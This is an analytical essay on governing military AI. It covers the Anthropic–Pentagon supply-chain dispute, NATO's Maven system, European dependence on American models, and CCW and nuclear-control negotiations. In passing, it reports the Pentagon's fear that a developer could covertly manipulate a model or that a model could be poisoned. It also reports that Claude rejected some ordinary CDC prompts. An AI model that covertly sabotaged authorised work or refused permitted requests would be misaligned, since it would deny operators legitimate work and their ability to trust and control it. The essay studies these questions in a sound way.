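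The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (the Pentagon's new name for itself), the court refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation during "an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority did not see this as a free speech case. It attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates.

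The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, despite the California ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

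Both lawsuits are about how far the Pentagon may go in excluding a supplier, not whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

### Elected governments and expert developers

Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander might have to follow one company's rules for the map and another's for the language model, and either company could change its rules under new management. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A crew defending a ship against a missile would not have time to call.

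This is a strong argument against giving a company any part in live decisions, but it is less clear that Anthropic wanted one. The judge in California found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage terms. An Anthropic executive did question the use of Claude in a particular operation when talking to another contractor, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

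Refusing to sell something for a particular use is also different from vetoing an operation. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one. Even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The argument from democracy supports that choice but gives much less support to the ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government did not defend in court.

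Anthropic argues that it knows Claude better than its customers do. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits were based on an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Two of the appeals judges unintentionally supported this argument at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried "that the model is still unpredictable" and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They were suggesting that the Pentagon had grounds to exclude Claude, but unpredictability is an equally good reason to keep a model away from the decision to fire.

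People can test reliability, though, so a restriction based on it should lapse once a model passes. Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and no test result would resolve that objection. The government has a stronger claim to make the decision itself when a restriction depends more on a company's values.

The developer's knowledge would probably be most useful as evidence for the senior officials who review autonomous weapons. They could insist on seeing the supplier's list of known failures along with the test results. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit by itself, because the Pentagon's directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite it. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, Anthropic's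 condition would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time, and its main effect would have been to bind later officials who thought differently.

Even if Anthropic had won the argument, its restriction on weapons that attack by themselves would have left most of the problems with human review unsolved. Claude was reportedly used in Iran to suggest targets to people, which the restriction did not cover. Neither of the two disputed terms sets a minimum time for those people to review a suggestion or specifies what they must check.

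### Maven at NATO

NATO also depends on an American supplier. In April 2025 it announced that it had bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase took six months, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. NATO said the system's uses include targeting, planning and combining intelligence, and that its components include large language models.

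NATO does not appear to have published how people approve a target in Maven, so outsiders can't tell whether an officer who accepts a proposal on screen is requesting another image or ordering a strike. Nor can they tell whether the system records how long the officer looked at the proposal. In Libya, national officers could refuse a target for their own forces, and nothing suggests that Maven has changed that. But to decide whether to refuse, those officers would need to see where the proposal came from.

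The limits on such a system may also come from a contract that NATO did not sign. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon through other companies' platforms, and those companies agreed to its usage policy. If a model inside NATO's Maven came with similar terms, those terms would be between Palantir and the developer. Headquarters staff might learn of a restriction only when the model refused a request. Something similar happened in 2025 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a more suitable set-up.

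American policy could also disrupt an allied system. If NATO's version had relied on Claude, and Palantir had chosen a single replacement for all its military customers, a dispute in Washington would have left allied officers working with a new model. What they had learned about the old model's mistakes would have been out of date.

### European dependence on American AI

EUISS, the EU's security research institute, warned around 2020 that allies without advanced military AI would come to depend on those that had it, including for collective decision-making. At the time, seven of the EU's 27 members accounted for 90% of European research and development in defence AI.

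Europe now depends on American money as well as American software. Kliman reports that investors put nearly $9 billion into European defence technology companies in 2025 and that Americans provided more than a third of it. The five leading American defence start-ups have won six contracts with European governments, and Europe's top five have won eight with the US government, so both sides would lose something by cutting ties. But these figures cover defence start-ups in general, and the balance is probably much less even for the most advanced AI models.

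In a study published on 24 November 2026, Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS, 2026) argues that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States, and that they especially need advanced models to coordinate attacks and other operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. It wants them to build an entire European AI industry and to introduce military AI faster, but coherently and safely. It also sees a cultural gap, with Washington increasingly putting speed first, as in the June presidential memorandum and the Pentagon's new AI strategy, while Europeans care more about whether AI is safe, transparent and accountable. The Pentagon strategy also contains the "any lawful use" order, so European buyers have some reason to wonder what limits an American product will come with.

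Similar worries came up that month at NATO Edge, a conference in Izmir, Turkey. According to The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* (2026), one of the main examples was Starshield, the military counterpart of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. Ukraine relies on these networks for battlefield communications, and restrictions on access to Starshield have raised concerns about a private company's influence over military operations. Analysts also pointed out that armies have to share sensitive data with such companies to connect their sensors and AI.

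Major General Rainer Beeck, NATO's cyberspace commander, called trust a major challenge. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the alliance's modernisation, said it was the most important thing, including trust in "decision-making tools". Allies need to trust that a supplier won't leak their data or cut them off, but trust in a tool's output can turn into automation bias.

### What the proposed remedies would do for oversight

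A European model would protect allies from a decision in Washington or California to cut them off, but by itself it would do little to help a reviewer who has two minutes per target. A French or German developer would also write usage terms, release new versions and keep secrets. A less accurate model could make oversight harder. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the errors in 1,000 proposals. An American model that is wrong 5% of the time would let 30 wrong targets through, while a European replacement that is wrong 8% of the time would let 48 through. The likeliest gain is bargaining power, since a government that is a developer's biggest customer can ask for a display that shows uncertainty, or a log of review times, and expect to get it.

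An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its numerical parameters, so anyone can run a copy. An army could keep such a model on its own computers, where nobody could withdraw or change it, and test it on secret data without showing the developer anything. This is useful for oversight because officers could train for years with a version whose behaviour they knew. But having the parameters doesn't explain why a model flagged a particular lorry. The army may also have no supplier obliged to warn it about newly discovered faults, and usage terms would be almost impossible to enforce. The Pentagon's fear of a poisoned model would also apply, so allies would need to know who trained the model.

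Contract rights give the buyer less independence but better oversight. With a right to freeze a version, the headquarters could delay the jump from 40 proposals an hour to 120 until it had found more reviewers or told the software to propose fewer targets. Freezing is possible, since the Claude models on Pentagon systems already stay the same until someone replaces them. A frozen model becomes outdated as the enemy changes its equipment, so the buyer should be able to delay an update without having to refuse it permanently. A right to inspect should cover the supplier's test results and known failures, and should require the supplier to pass on failures that other customers report.

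Allies could also demand notice before a supplier withdraws. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and a small ally would need at least as long.

Getting a supplier to agree is difficult. Even the Pentagon has struggled to acquire the rights it wants in AI systems, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* criticises it for resorting to threats and punitive measures. A Baltic defence ministry can't make such threats, so it would do better to negotiate jointly with other allies. Kliman suggests that governments distinguish between kinds of sovereignty, such as industrial, data and operational, and decide which they must protect fully. For human oversight, operational control should come first. An ally might accept an American model if it ran on the ally's own computers and changed only when the ally agreed.

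Shared testing would leave Europe as dependent as before, but it would give small countries evidence that they could not produce alone. The tests would have to include the people who review the model's proposals, working at the pace they would face in war, and allies would have to repeat them for each new version. They would not replace certification or reliably expose a deliberately hidden fault. They could, however, answer the factual question in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without people, and neither side appears to have published test results that would let an ally check his claim.

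## Whether allies need a treaty or voluntary commitments

A contract with a supplier does not stop a government from changing its own policy. Governments that want promises from one another can sign a political declaration, which states what they intend to do but has no legal force. They can also pass a resolution in the UN General Assembly, which is only a recommendation, or conclude a treaty, which creates legal duties only for the states that join it.

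### The American declaration and the three summits

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 governments later endorsed. They agreed that their armed forces should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, train staff to avoid automation bias, test systems throughout their life and be able to switch them off. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons, the declaration also covers decision-support systems.

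The declaration sets no authorisation threshold, and nobody checks whether endorsers comply. It led to a plenary meeting and working groups, but according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, that process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025. The declaration thus lost much of its practical value without the United States having to renounce it.

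Washington launched the declaration at the first of three REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea initiated. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the summits' results. More than 50 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the outcome of the 2023 summit in The Hague. More than 60 endorsed the 2024 document from Seoul, including the United States but not China. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

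Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers, 24 of them NATO members. The eight allies not on the list are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. None appears to have publicly explained its absence. The American absence fits a wider change in US policy. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, and warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over its forces. Proximity to Russia cannot fully explain the other absences, since Finland, Norway and Ukraine endorsed the document.

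An endorsement is also weak evidence of a government's view on binding rules. Turkey is on Spain's list, but it told the UN expert group in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty, according to a UN transcript.

### What the September text kept and lost

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that regulates different kinds of weapon in separate protocols. Its expert group on autonomous weapons had 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 to work out elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a text.

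The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Each government could recognise something in the phrase, because "judgement" is the American term, "context-appropriate" is the British one and "control" is what most European governments ask for. The text the group adopted on the night of 4 September 2026 seems to have dropped "context-appropriate". Delegates discussing it a week later referred simply to control and human judgement, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Italy's delegate said that people can exercise both directly or indirectly, which could easily include prior control.

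The group agreed for the first time on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Britain, which had refused in 2024 to adopt any definition for fear of a ban, warmly welcomed the report. The agreed measures include a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on targets, area and duration, and the ability to stop a weapon where feasible (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026, citing UN documents). States should also guard against automation bias, and responsibility can't pass to a machine.

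The deletions mainly concern the weapon itself. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the deletions. Brazil complained that the group had also removed a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit.

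Suppose a drone recognises tanks well in clear weather, but nobody can predict what it will attack in fog. Under the December draft, an army could not use it in fog. Under the September text, the army gains no new freedom, because humanitarian law still forbids indiscriminate attacks. But the government lawyer reviewing the drone no longer has an agreed text that explicitly requires its effects to be predictable.

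France listed other gaps, including the lack of limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. This omission is a problem for France because its proposed ban depends on distinguishing weapons that carry out their assigned mission from weapons that can change it. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. But after "a few nights rest", Germany's delegate called the text an excellent result, given how many ways the talks could have failed.

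The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the final text does not include one. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's members had to decide what to do with this text at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Their proposals were far apart:

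| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| A proposal in a conference paper | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| The decision | A document whose legal status is open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

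The decision came on the night of 20 to 21 November. The experts must now write a full document instead of a set of elements, which is some progress, but their instructions do not include the word "negotiate". Their 2028 report is supposed to recommend whether states should adopt the document as a binding protocol, and they must agree on that recommendation by consensus too. They have 20 days of meetings for all this, ten fewer than the previous group had for the elements alone.

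*You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, but the conference's final document does not name the objectors. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### Where the main allies stand

The United States argued in a paper before the conference that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology and military practice change, and that states could apply it at once without ratifying it. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on autonomous weapons, and that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians.

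At the September preparatory meeting, Britain wanted a new mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus, but it did not call for treaty negotiations. This fits its general preference for norms and positive obligations over a ban.

France was willing to negotiate an instrument but acknowledged that others disagreed, and offered to work towards a mandate everyone could accept. Germany spoke of "a meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be binding, even though its government had told parliament in 2026 that it sought an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. Neither country joined the seven that demanded a protocol within a year. Both appear to want the ban, but not enough to risk losing US participation in the process.

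Other allies have taken clearer positions. Belgium was the only NATO member among the seven. Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group quoted in Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, named Norway, Brazil and Ireland as leaders of the push for negotiations.

In the General Assembly, the United States is almost isolated among its allies. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported 156 votes in favour at the committee stage. On 29 October 2026 the same committee called on them to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to five with nine abstentions. The United States was the only NATO member to vote against, alongside Russia, North Korea, Belarus and Israel, while China abstained.

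Votes like these exaggerate the readiness for a treaty, because a government gives up very little by supporting a resolution. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a campaign count of 130 countries that support a binding instrument, while Human Rights Watch counts 76 that are willing to start negotiating now, 70 of them CCW members. That number has grown quickly. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that only 42 countries had joined a similar statement a year earlier. The 70 are a majority of the CCW's members, but under the consensus rule a majority cannot start negotiations.

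### One drone under five sets of rules

Suppose a NATO member wants to field a drone that searches a five-kilometre square for 20 minutes, recognises enemy soldiers by their shape and attacks them without anyone's approval. The drone never leaves its area or changes its orders.

| Instrument | New legal duty for the state | Could it field the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 declaration | None, though it has agreed that it should review and test the drone | Yes |
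| The A Coruña document | None, though it has endorsed national policies that keep people responsible | Yes |
| The September 2026 elements | None, though it should limit targets, area and duration | Yes |
| A treaty on the Franco-German model | To keep the drone under human control, review it and test it | Probably |
| A treaty with the ICRC's additions | Not to develop or use weapons that people trigger by their presence | No |

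Existing humanitarian law applies in every row, so using the drone near a village might still be unlawful. But only the last treaty would prevent the army from stocking it. The content of a rule can therefore matter more than its legal form. A treaty that bans only weapons beyond all human control might change less in practice than a voluntary pledge never to let machines search for and attack people.

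The Geneva texts also don't apply to software that only proposes targets. Even the strictest treaty in the table would not have addressed an outdated database entry for a school, or a reviewer who has 20 seconds per name. The 2023 declaration and the REAIM documents cover such software but aren't binding. States held a separate three-day UN meeting on military AI in June 2026, which Just Security had expected to help prepare for a formal process.

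### What a treaty would add

Austria warned the September meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Allies know this problem well, because a shared targeting network may have to apply several countries' thresholds to the same launcher. A treaty that all of them joined could replace some of those differences with one rule. Its wording would need to be specific, because 32 governments can each interpret "control and human judgement" differently, even in a binding text.

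Durability is a better argument for a treaty. One election stopped work on the American declaration, and the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite its directive. A state that wants to leave the CCW or one of its protocols must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. Governments can still leave, as some have left the mine treaty, but they must do it openly and defend the decision at home.

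Supporters also hope that a ban would create a stigma that influences even countries that don't join it. Their best precedent is the CCW's 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people, which states adopted before any army had used such weapons and which had 111 parties by May 2026. However, armies had other ways to do what a blinding laser does, and the protocol's ban is easy to understand. Drones that keep attacking after losing their radio link are already valuable in Ukraine, and a lawful one might differ from a forbidden one by a few lines of code. A stigma would probably attach more easily to machines that hunt people than to machines that "operate outside human control", because the public could tell when somebody had used the first kind.

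### What voluntary rules do better

The American timetable does not support the claim that voluntary rules are faster than a treaty. The United States wanted until the end of 2029 for the first version of its non-binding document, while the seven countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have agreed to be bound, so even with slow ratification it might have taken effect at about the same time. The claim is more convincing for later changes. If a new kind of weapon appeared in 2031, officials could amend a guideline within months, whereas some parliaments would have to ratify an amended protocol.

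The technology is hard to define, so a treaty written around today's drones could miss a group of AI agents that split finding, choosing and attacking a target among several machines. Singapore argued that a premature treaty would not be the "gold standard" that many consider binding law to be, particularly if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Switzerland suggested combining legally binding rules with politically binding ones. Governments could put a few stable prohibitions in the protocol and keep the details of testing and interface design in guidance that experts revise every year. This seems the most sensible design, although it would satisfy neither the United States, which sees no need for new law, nor campaigners who want the details to be binding too.

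The evidence is mixed on whether voluntary rules keep the major powers involved. The number of superpowers endorsing the outcome of the REAIM summits fell from two to one to none, but the United States, Russia and China all accepted the September text in Geneva. They could do so partly because nobody had decided whether it would be binding, and partly because the group had cut what they disliked. Russia calls human control important but wants each state to choose its own "forms and methods". An agreement that Moscow, Washington and Brussels can all sign is unlikely to stop any of them from building a weapon it wants.

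The alternative is to negotiate in the General Assembly, where supporters could adopt a treaty by majority vote and no opponent could remove its predictability clause. But the opponents would then not join. Just Security expected loud calls for this route if the expert group did not receive a full mandate to negotiate, and the November decision fell short of one.

### Checking compliance

Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have trouble identifying a forbidden drone because its software can be changed. A state could show them software that asks an operator to approve every target, then install a different version on the first day of a war. Inspectors would need continuing access to the software to rule this out, and few armed forces would allow it. Turkey said in its September statement that nothing in the agreed text requires states to share source code or training data.

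Evidence from the battlefield might not help much either. Five years after the UN report on the Kargu-2 in Libya, it is still unclear whether the drone chose its own targets. Investigators would need the logs, which the state under suspicion would normally hold.

Supporters of a treaty can answer that the laser protocol has no inspectors and that much of humanitarian law works without them. States could also verify the procedures around a weapon, which is easier than verifying the weapon itself. They could exchange their weapons review methods, training standards and summaries of serious incidents. The United States itself has proposed voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to these weapons. Such exchanges would not expose a state determined to cheat, but they would help allies, who mostly worry about each other's carelessness.

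Weak verification is also a poor reason to prefer a declaration to a treaty, because nobody verifies declarations. It is a better reason to be careful about what a treaty forbids. Honest members could tolerate the risk of a secret violation that brought little advantage, but probably not the risk of one that let an enemy's drones fly through jamming that grounded their own.

### When rivals and allies stay out

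Russia has voted against negotiations and China has abstained, so a treaty concluded soon would probably bind neither. This is the strongest objection to a treaty for Estonia or Poland. They would lose little from a ban on weapons that rewrite their own missions, but more from a ban on drones that target people, because infantry are a large part of any invading force. Front-line states might accept a ban on such drones only with a right to suspend it if an attacker used them first, which would weaken the protection for civilians when they needed it.

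If the United States did not join a treaty, allies that did would face a different problem, because they would have to fight alongside a force with other rules. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is a precedent, since most NATO members have joined it and the United States has not. Article 21 lets members take part in operations with countries that still use the weapons, but members may not use cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request them when they alone control the choice of munitions.

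Suppose Belgium joined a treaty against people-hunting drones on the same terms. A Belgian officer could keep working with an American unit that had such drones but could not request one for a strike. This rule would be harder to apply to an automatic network. If a Belgian sensor spotted a squad of soldiers and the network automatically assigned an American drone, Belgium would have helped start an attack that its treaty forbade, even though nobody had requested the drone. A new treaty would therefore need a rule for shared data as well as for requests. Without one, each ally's lawyers would have to decide whether their country could connect its sensors at all.

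### Nuclear weapons as a test of narrow agreement

States that cannot agree on rules for weapons in general might still agree to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons.

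Extending the promise of human control over nuclear decisions to other countries proved difficult. The first version of the American declaration, in February 2023, asked every endorser to make the promise, but the November 2023 version left it out. At Seoul in 2024, China refused to endorse the summit document, mainly because of its wording on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security. Yet two months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China evidently could accept the principle, but it may have preferred to offer it directly to the United States, or it may have objected to the Seoul wording.

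The 2022 promise covers more than the Lima statement. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. A launch ordered by the president alone would satisfy the Lima statement even if, much like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, the president relied on a false alarm that nobody had checked. The 2022 promise also covers actions that inform the decision, so people would have to be involved in assessing the warning as well.

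States have not agreed to anything beyond such statements. A commission of experts set up through the REAIM process recommended a binding treaty on human control of nuclear decisions, but the A Coruña document left it out. In 2025 Mexico introduced a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including the three that had made the 2022 promise. RSIS thinks nuclear powers do not want any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

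A binding rule should also be easier to agree on for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. It would concern a few governments and a decision that leaders expect never to take, and no nuclear power says it wants a machine to take it. Conventional forces make thousands of targeting decisions a day, and some gain an advantage by automating part of this work. If nuclear powers will not accept a binding rule that matches their own stated policy, they are even less likely to accept one that would make them give up weapons they plan to use. For now, the firmest proposed rule is a national one, the ban on AI launch decisions in the Senate's draft defence bill.
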